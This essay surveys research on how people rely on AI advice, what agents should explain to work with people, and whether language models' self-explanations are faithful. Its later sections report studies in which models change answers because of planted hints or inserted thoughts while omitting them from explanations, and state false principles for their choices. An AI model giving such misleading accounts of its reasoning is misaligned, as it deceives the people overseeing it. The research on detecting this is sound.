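Suppose the manager has nine equally informative clues about a pair of records, and alone she is right 76 percent of the time. The assistant has only one of those clues, and she trusts the assistant fully. That clue then counts double, so she is more easily misled when it points the wrong way. By Kong and colleagues' formula, her accuracy falls to 75.2 percent. A more capable assistant with three of her nine clues lowers it further, to 74.8 percent, because more of her evidence has the wrong weight. If the assistant has all nine, she is back at 76 percent, since doubling every clue changes none of her answers.

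An AI usually has some clues that the worker lacks, and these can make up for the double counting. In the model, a worker with a trust weight of 1 does worse with a weak AI than without it only if she already has more than half of its clues. With a trust weight of 0.5, the threshold is three quarters. Distrust can therefore protect her, but it also makes her waste new evidence from a strong AI. This complicates trust calibration, because the level of trust that produces the most right answers may not match the system's ability. If she allows for the overlap and weighs the AI's evidence correctly, she never does worse with the AI than without it.

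Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with one of two language models from 2024. They used 2,199 cases in which a person first answered alone and the AI then gave a single answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2 percent before the AI's help to 82.4 percent after it. Even so, people gave the AI's evidence only about 28.5 percent of the weight it should have had. People using GPT-4o, the stronger model, were right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for GPT-4o alone.

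These data show underreliance, not harm from double counting. At a trust weight of 0.285, a worker who ignored the overlap completely would need to share about 86 percent of a weak AI's clues before the AI made her less accurate. Kong and colleagues estimated the actual overlap at 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They also rejected the hypothesis that people ignored the overlap completely. The model explains how a better AI could lower someone's accuracy, but ChatBench contains no clear case of this.

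Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 percent of disagreements, compared with 70 percent for people, and raised accuracy to 87.7 percent. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than people. Kong and colleagues think people did better with Llama because they could read and judge the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not.

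Riedl and Weidmann also analysed ChatBench, but found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71 percent, while Kong and colleagues put it at 88.4 percent. Much of this gap probably arises because Kong and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI committed to an answer. So whether people achieved complementary performance on ChatBench depends on how the AI's accuracy alone is measured.

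### Questionnaires and competing scores

How much people say they trust a system predicts their behaviour poorly, although asking them is much easier than recording their first and final answers. In a questionnaire study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about 82 percent of the variation in following unexplained. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found only a weak correlation between reported trust and agreement among 300 people who judged which students might drop out of university.

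Even a strong correlation would not be enough, because people can follow advice often without following it at the right times. Reported confidence has a similar weakness. When Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent but left confidence almost unchanged. Adding an explanation raised confidence but not accuracy. Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour. For example, Skitka's students said the aid let them off-load responsibility.

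Researchers who measure behaviour don't agree on what to count, so two studies could report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person thought at first. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only the cases where the person's first answer was right. The other two classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Without an explanation, the manager accepts 17 of the assistant's 20 wrong verdicts, an overreliance rate of 85 percent by the first method. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude the eight pairs on which her own first answer was wrong, which leaves nine out of twelve, or 75 percent.

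The review also points out that these measures suit tasks with a fixed right answer, which much of what language models produce doesn't have. For example, the manager can't calculate relative AI reliance for a draft letter to a customer.

### What participants could have known

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) objects that researchers often judge people against answers those people could not have worked out. If a forecast gives a high chance of rain, taking an umbrella is a good decision even if the day stays dry. The paper argues that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if it gives them enough information to identify the best decision.

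They illustrate this with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that will be late or turn down one that will be on time. For each flight, they see a model's prediction and a vaguely described confidence score. They know that the model is right 80 percent of the time, but not how common delays are.

How often a model's predictions of delay are right depends on how common delays are. Suppose the model is right about 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If 50 flights in 100 are late, it predicts a delay for 40 of them and for 10 punctual flights, so its predictions of delay are right 80 percent of the time. If only 5 in 100 are late, it predicts a delay for 4 of them and for 19 punctual flights, so these predictions are right only 17 percent of the time. Ignoring a predicted delay is a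 mistake in the first case but sensible in the second, and participants can't tell which case they are in.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition. In some other studies the information was misleading, often because researchers reported a model's general accuracy and then showed participants cases on which its accuracy differed. Researchers have a practical reason to select cases, since a model that is right 98 percent of the time gives them only two errors to study in every 100 cases. The hotel-review model was normally right 86 percent of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which half of its advice was wrong and told participants nothing specific about its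 performance.

The objection also applies to the manager's 100 pairs. If she can't tell from the 44 disagreements who is right, her best policy is to accept the assistant's verdict every time and score 80. Her relative self-reliance would then be zero even though she has no bias, and nobody in her position could reach 92. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for errors that follow no detectable pattern. A low score may therefore mean either that she ignored useful evidence or that she had none.

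Hullman and colleagues do not reject experiments that fall short of their standard. If researchers randomly give some people an explanation and those people get more answers right, the explanation helped, even if nobody can say how well the people without it should have done. This matters for language models because someone who asks one about tax law rarely knows how often it gets such questions wrong. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, a researcher can't call her reliance biased, but can still test whether an explanation would help her get more answers right.

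## What a system must be able to explain in order to work with people

Most experiments on reliance give a person one piece of advice to accept or reject. Shared work usually lasts longer, and the task may change. Besides judging the machine's output, the person has to plan her own next step, notice trouble early and redirect the machine when it goes wrong. An explanation that helps her judge the output may not help with these other tasks.

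### What partners need from each other

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues start from how people coordinate with one another and argue that joint activity has four requirements. The participants must enter into a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals. They must be able to predict one another's actions reasonably well. They must be directable, meaning that each can adjust what the others do as conditions and priorities change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

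Common ground takes effort even among people. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander phoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the display could not show who had noticed.

Machines were much worse at this. Airline pilots sometimes could not work out what their flight management system was doing, why it was doing it or what it would do next. Klein and colleagues concluded that a machine should make its state, its limits and its upcoming actions obvious to the people working with it. Like Norman, they doubted that alarms would achieve this, because alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. They also wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact.

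In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues put interdependence at the centre of design. A robot needs little coordination if a person steers it by remote control or if it works entirely alone. But when each party's work depends on the other's, designers have to ask what each needs from the other. Several of the same researchers later reduced the answer to three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing.

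These requirements come from observation and design experience, not from experiments comparing teams with and without them. Still, they show why a working partner needs more than reasons for an answer.

### Six explanations in one task

The two groups of researchers' requirements imply at least six kinds of explanation that a machine should give, though neither group lists them. Suppose the sales manager's company is opening a shop in Leeds. She tells her assistant to invite customers who live near the shop, leave out anyone who has complained this year, and send the invitations next Friday. The assistant can search the customer database and send emails.

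To be predictable, a system has to report what it is about to do and why. Before inviting customers to a shop opening, an explaining system might tell the manager that it will email the 640 who live within 20 miles, because few visitors to the company's other shops live further away. The number lets her predict what will happen this time, and the reason lets her predict what the system will do for the next opening. An instruction-following system sends the emails and reports the number afterwards. If the shop holds only 200 people, she then has to withdraw several hundred invitations.

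She may also want to know why the assistant chose one thing and not another. She asks why the list includes Harrogate but not York, and the assistant replies that York is 22 miles away and the limit is 20. She knows that York has a fast train to Leeds, so she can see that distance is the wrong test. With only the list, she would have to infer the rule by comparing addresses. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives a military example. A system plans around three constraints, and the operator knows that one of them is unimportant. The operator can tell the system to ignore it, but only if she knows that the system was considering it. The answer also has to be true, and a language model may give an inaccurate account of its own reasoning.

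Observability requires a system to state its assumptions and limits. The assistant has only billing addresses, so it assumes that customers live where their bills go, and it has no address for 70 people. The instruction-following version returns a list that looks complete, and the manager has no reason to suspect that it leaves out those 70 people or includes 30 customers in Cornwall whose bills go to an accountant in Leeds.

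The Basic Compact commits both parties to the goal of a request as well as its wording, so a system should report when an instruction conflicts with its evident purpose. Suppose a manager tells a system to invite the company's 640 customers to an event, except those in the complaints log. The log also contains ordinary questions about late deliveries, so this would exclude 180 customers, including many regular buyers. The manager presumably wanted to avoid annoying people who were already unhappy. The system should point out the problem and offer to leave out only the 25 customers whose complaints are still open. If it removes all 180 without comment, she may never learn why so few regulars came. If it silently invites the other 155, it might have misread her purpose, and she would not know that it had departed from her instruction.

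Some instructions are ambiguous. On a Wednesday, "next Friday" can mean in two days or in nine. The instruction-following version picks one, and if it picks wrongly, the manager finds out when the replies arrive. Asking also takes time, so a system should not ask about everything. Suppose the assistant would guess the date correctly nine times in ten, and a wrong date would take two hours to fix. Guessing would then add 12 minutes of work on average, while answering a question takes 30 seconds, so the assistant should ask. If the doubt is about the heading's colour, which takes a minute to change, guessing with the same odds would add six seconds on average, so the assistant should just choose.

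Directability depends on how the system responds to a correction. When the manager says that York belongs on the list because of the train, a system that explains itself adds the York customers, reports how many there are, and asks whether the same reasoning applies to Doncaster. A system that adds York without comment leaves her to find every similar town herself. It could also switch from distance to travel time without telling her, and drop some villages she expected on the list. Klein and colleagues count repairing mistaken shared assumptions as part of the Basic Compact. A correction repairs them reliably only if she can see how the assistant interpreted it.

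Until recently, such exchanges were hard to build. The 2018 article suggested adding a chat box to a military simulator, but warned that it would need either extensively trained operators or a machine that was good at interpreting ordinary language. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but they may not ask the right questions or object at the right moments.

### Three levels of transparency

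Military researchers have tested parts of this list with simulated robots and vehicles. Many of them use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a pilot perceives nearby aircraft, understands what they are doing and projects what they will do next. Chen and colleagues asked what a machine must display for its operator to do the same with the machine.

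At the first level, the machine shows its current state, goals and plan. At the second, it gives its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered. At the third, it shows what it expects to happen, how likely that is and what it is uncertain about. For the Leeds invitations, the first level is the plan to email 640 people, and the second is the finding that visitors rarely travel more than 20 miles. The third might be an estimate that 60 people will come, with a warning that the estimate is based on openings in smaller towns. An operator does not always need all three levels. Someone with seconds to decide may want only the plan and its expected result.

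Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the levels with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, planning software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the second choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Participants received this information in messages, so they had a way to spot the bad recommendations.

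DST Group, the research organisation of Australia's defence department, gives the detailed results in a review of five transparency studies. The figures for the plan alone are calculated from the improvements reported in that review. The last column combines the two rates for five good recommendations and three bad ones.

| What the software displayed | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right decisions in 8 missions |
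|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 5.5 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

The reasoning helped people both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good plans, but it led them to reject bad ones more often, by another 14 percentage points. People became better at telling good plans from bad, as the two rates added up to 131 percent with neither kind of information, 154 percent with the reasoning and 170 percent with both. A sum of 100 percent would be no better than chance. Their overall agreement with the software barely changed, at roughly 64, 67 and 63 percent of missions. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow them down.

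This is unusually good evidence for explanation, but the conditions were favourable. The supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a language model can support a wrong answer with wrong reasons. The uncertainty messages were also specific. One told participants that it was uncertain how fog would affect speed, which gave them something particular to think about, unlike a general warning that the plan might be wrong. Participants saw these messages only in addition to the system's reasoning, so the experiment can't show how well the messages would work alone.

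Later experiments gave mixed results. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display and separated uncertainty from other predictions. People again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to decide. DST Group noted that the initial report lacked the statistics needed to judge the differences. In another study, people worked with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Predictions helped them understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its actions, but adding its uncertainty brought no further benefit.

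Extra detail can even undo the benefit of a reason. In a simulated convoy, people accepted fewer bad recommendations to change route when the message gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The improvement largely disappeared when the message also said how old the report was. Fog reported an hour ago could still be there or could have cleared, and the message did not help people decide which. People also reported the least trust in the version that led to the best decisions, so a designer relying on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong message.

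Reasons helped in that experiment when people knew little about the alternative route. In a second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the reasons gave no clear benefit. They seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. DST Group concluded that researchers still did not know how much information to give, or of what type. The right amount and type depend at least partly on what the person already knows, since a reason for choosing a route is most useful to someone who knows little about the route.

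### "How" and "why" in a car

A driver has much less time for explanations than someone planning a mission. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator with automatic emergency braking. The students drove a 12-kilometre course with debris, jaywalkers and other hazards. When the car braked for a hazard, some heard a "how" message ("Car is braking"), some heard a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both in one sentence and some heard nothing.

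Students who heard only the "how" message crossed the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, versus 1.06 for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which they still had to do. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A simpler possibility is that the message drew attention to the car when drivers needed to look at the road.

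On its own, the "why" message had no measurable effect on driving compared with silence, though it did raise drivers' acceptance of the car, an index that combined ratings such as "helpful" and "reliable". Adding it to the "how" message prevented the harm that the "how" message did alone. The groups differed on only one of six driving measures, road-edge crossings. With six independent measures and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26 percent. The road-edge result passed a stricter 1 percent threshold, for which the chance is about 6 percent.

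Koo and colleagues report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, although it was associated with the fewest crossings. Their printed scores contradict their description of drivers' feelings. They state that higher scores mean more positive feelings, but they give the combined message 15.57 and the condition they describe as most positive 11.75. If the written description is right, drivers liked the safest message least, and a preference survey would have led a carmaker to drop it.

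In the SAT model, "Car is braking" is first-level information and "Obstacle ahead" is close to second-level. But "Obstacle ahead" also describes the road, and a driver can use that information without caring how the car reached its decision. Some of the benefit of reasons in the convoy experiment may likewise have come from what they revealed about the surroundings, since "dense fog" describes the route as well as giving a reason for leaving it.

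A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, describes four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads. Drivers strongly preferred to know what the car was doing. Advance alerts made them less anxious and more alert, but several messages at once overwhelmed them. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*.

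### What AI companies ask of their assistants

The companies that build AI assistants now publish rules of conduct for them, which cover many of the same topics. OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models must interpret specific instructions and also understand what people intend, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions do not mention.

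For the Leeds invitations, that should mean noticing that the complaints log is a poor guide to who is unhappy. But a model that is good at guessing what people want might act on its guess without explaining it. Other parts of the Spec discourage this. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds that models should make errors and risks visible and not evade correction.

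OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answer. This matters for when an assistant should ask questions or object, where the principle is easy to accept. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant should ask before it emails 640 people on the wrong day and should not ask about the colour of a heading, so a useful example would fall between the two.

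Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to be honest about its confidence and its mistakes, and to point out when a course of action looks wrong while leaving the decision to the person it works for. Claude need not always give its reasons for declining a request, but it should not conceal that it is declining.

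The constitution also says that waiting for a reply on a long task can waste hours, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. For example, if the assistant prepares the Leeds invitations, marks the date as doubtful and carries on with the guest list, the manager can settle the date whenever she next looks.

### The case for tools

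Many machines work well without explaining anything, and people don't want explanations from a calculator or a thermostat. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily hand tasks to simple machines whose design makes it clear how they work, but are reluctant to trust complex ones as much. They also point out that a machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict. Designers therefore create some of the need for explanation through the features they choose to add.

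Explanations also take time to read, and their value depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the manager runs a task 100 times a month and spends 30 seconds reading a note about each run, or 50 minutes in total. If the tool makes one mistake in 1,000 runs, and each mistake takes two hours to fix, then even notes that exposed every mistake would save her only 12 minutes a month on average. With one mistake in 50 runs, they would save four hours. Klein and colleagues list limiting the time and effort that coordination takes as one of their ten challenges, and they expect every team member to help with it.

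The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools rather than teammates. He thinks the comparison with human teams leads designers to imitate people and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge databases and displaying the results. He also thinks it blurs responsibility, which should stay with the people who build and use a machine. He prefers interfaces that let users see and control what will happen, so that they seldom need an explanation afterwards. For example, a loan applicant who can move sliders for income and loan size and watch the decision change may learn more than one who receives a paragraph of reasons.

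Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, want machines to work less like tools and more like teammates. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. A preview of the guest list, a map with an adjustable boundary and an undo button would give the manager much of the observability, predictability and directability that Johnson and colleagues ask for, without requiring her to think of the assistant as a colleague. If she could click on a date in a calendar, the assistant wouldn't need to ask what she meant by "next Friday".

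Shneiderman's advice is strongest when designers know in advance what users will need to see and change. The manager could use a slider for distance because distance is an obvious choice in planning an invitation. Designers are much less likely to have built a control for customers who are in the complaints log only because they once asked about a late delivery, so if the assistant finds such a problem during the task, it has to tell her. A language model takes on many tasks that have no special interface, and its failures are harder to anticipate than a thermostat's, so it will need to explain itself more often than a conventional tool does.

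## Whether the explanation reports what the system actually did

When the manager's assistant left York off the guest list, it could point to the rule it had applied, a 20-mile limit. But many of a language model's decisions don't come from a rule that anyone could look up. If she asks the assistant to pick out this month's angry emails, and then asks why it picked a particular one, the model writes its explanation the same way it wrote its list, one fragment of a word at a time, choosing each based on the text so far.

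Nothing in this process requires the model to consult a record of how it reached its decision. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies during training, and these are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word. Anthropic says it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do. An explanation can still be right, because whatever in the email led to the decision may also shape the explanation. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, notes that asking for an explanation may influence the model's decision.

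### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it seems coherent and understandable to people, without being faithful to what determined the output. Suppose the model's explanation for picking the email is that the customer threatens to close her account. This is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model would have picked the same email without the threat and would not have picked it without the capital letters in the subject line. The manager would have to change the email and run the model again to discover this, because reading the explanation more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

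*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Here, the manager would expect the assistant to catch every customer who threatens to leave, but it would miss those who do so politely.

### Hints that models don't mention

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add hints to a model's prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such hints systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step explanations.

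In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models that write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models with reasoning traces mentioned cues significantly more often than models without traces.

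Young has since tested 12 openly available models, most of them newer, on 498 questions with six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the trace acknowledged it 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent when it was a reminder of the model's own supposed earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, compared with 39 percent in the other study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the criteria broader. Two methods of judging the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent. Quoting any one of these numbers as a model's definitive faithfulness rate would be a mistake.

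Most users read the answer and not the trace, and the two can differ. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that such gaps were about as common after short traces as after long ones, so models don't seem to need long deliberation to leave the hint out. The prompt asked for a choice of one option, so some answers may instead have omitted the hint because they gave few reasons of any kind.

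The contents of a reasoning trace can change the answer, not just comment on it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' traces, and the models changed their answers accordingly. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible insertions 35.3 percent of the time and extreme ones 5.1 percent of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), however, argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can report everything that went into an answer. They had models answer each question many times and estimated how often at least one explanation would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimate for one small model reached nearly 90 percent within 16 tries. More tries made little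 difference when they conveyed the hint through formatting or hidden data.

This supports their argument for some hints, but the manager normally reads one explanation, not sixteen. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its answers, independently each time, would still score about 90 percent on this measure. An explanation that omits the hint lacks the information she most needs if the hint decided the answer.

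Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning trace matter by reading it. They took traces for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded when this changed a particular later sentence. Then they showed 80 people four candidate sentences and asked which one's removal had changed the later sentence. Across 50 such questions, people were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

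In one trace, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which contains no information about the problem. The test is harsh, since changing a later sentence doesn't necessarily change the final answer. Still, the result suggests that the argument readers see in the trace differs from the one the model follows.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test, because they sway newer models less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property researchers call simulatability.

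Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as a reason. An observer sees the question, the answer and a description of a second patient, who is younger but otherwise the same. The observer predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The model then answers the question for the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right. This second question is called a counterfactual because it asks what the model would have answered if some detail had been different.

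Mayne and colleagues repeat this over many pairs of questions and calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

For example, the manager might predict whether her assistant will pick each of 100 further emails as angry. Without its explanations she gets 70 right, and with them 79. The explanations have removed 9 of her 30 mistakes, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. Going from 90 to 93 would also be a gain of 30 percent, because it would remove 3 of 10 mistakes. A gain of 100 percent would mean that her predictions became perfect with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that they got worse.

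The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets included predictions about heart disease, income and employees who might resign, as well as moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as observers. Explanations improved their predictions of every model, with normalized gains between 11 and 37 percent. These are some of the results:

| Model that explained itself | Right predictions without explanation | Right predictions with explanation | Normalized gain | Explanations that misled all five observers |
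|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Even the best explanations left about two thirds of the observers' mistakes in place. Some of these were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict however good its explanations are. But inconsistency accounts for less than half of the remaining mistakes in the two models for which the researchers calculated its effect. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations removed 35.6 percent of the mistakes, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have avoided 77.8 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9 and 91 percent.

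For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared reasoning traces with explanations written for the user. The explanations produced larger gains, although the traces were more than five times as long. Traces may reveal more planted hints, but short explanations seem easier to use.

#### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A sensible explanation might help an observer no matter who wrote it, because it draws attention to details that usually matter. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with other models'. This is evidence that a model can report something about itself that an outsider would miss, though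 about nine tenths of the gain did not depend on such self-knowledge.

Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to overestimate how often small changes to a question would change the answer. Explanations cut this error by roughly a third to a half. The two most accurate observers gained only about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

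Larger models do not always explain themselves better. In the Qwen family, gains rose steadily with size, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a different test, in which models had to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Both results may be right, because knowing one change that would flip an answer is a narrower skill than explaining a decision.

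#### A principle that failed

Across the models, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders. The principle still favoured continuing, but the model chose to swerve into the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

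Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for predictions about diabetes. The other datasets give little support for the idea that models misreport their reasons mainly to hide social bias. For predictions about income, explanations were misleading more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. Models apparently have difficulty describing how they weigh ordinary evidence.

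### How much people gain

Since all the observers were language models, these gains show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people can use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included 28 human volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then made another prediction, this time with GPT-4's explanation.

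The volunteers' accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of about 5 percent by Mayne and colleagues' formula. With roughly 700 predictions in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. However, their average confidence that they could predict the model rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

According to the volunteers' notes, an explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. One volunteer read that certain programmes give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred how the model would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. But sometimes the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not discussed, so the volunteer had no basis for predicting the answer. Persuasive details could also lead volunteers away from a correct first guess. One explanation compared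 mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign of how the model would judge police officers.

Hong and Roth gave a similar task to two language models, whose accuracy rose by about 15 and 30 percentage points. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in this kind of experiment. The volunteers read explanations by GPT-4, now an old model, and answered questions about general knowledge. People might gain more from a newer model's explanation of a medical prediction, but Mayne and colleagues' results can't establish that.

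### Explaining unexpected behaviour

People most want an explanation when a model does something strange, but the evidence for those cases is less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched models' responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then looked for the cause by editing the prompts and comparing repeated responses to each version. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The investigator traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt, after finding that the story stayed a comedy with "love" in place of "hooked on".

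The researchers also asked two models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations did not help other models predict which edits would make a difference. After being trained to give better explanations, the two models began to name specific causes confidently but were often wrong. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the tasks. A prediction about heart disease depends on a short list of details, so an explanation has a good chance of naming the right ones, whereas almost any phrase in a long conversation could have caused the model's response. The studies' findings on self-knowledge also differ. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical examples of one model's behaviour, and that model was no better than the other at predicting that behaviour. Mayne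 and colleagues found a small advantage for self-prediction, but it is unclear whether it would hold beyond short, structured questions.

### When the true cause matters

As with the duplicate customers, a sound reason is enough for the manager to judge a single answer, but she needs the true cause when she wants to know something beyond it.

One such purpose is predicting how the system will handle the next case. If the manager believes that her assistant looks for customers' threats to close their accounts, she may let it sort thousands of emails on its own. But if it actually looks for capital letters, she will be trusting it to catch threats that aren't in capitals, which it will miss. This can happen even if its average score is good, because her trust is based on the wrong feature.

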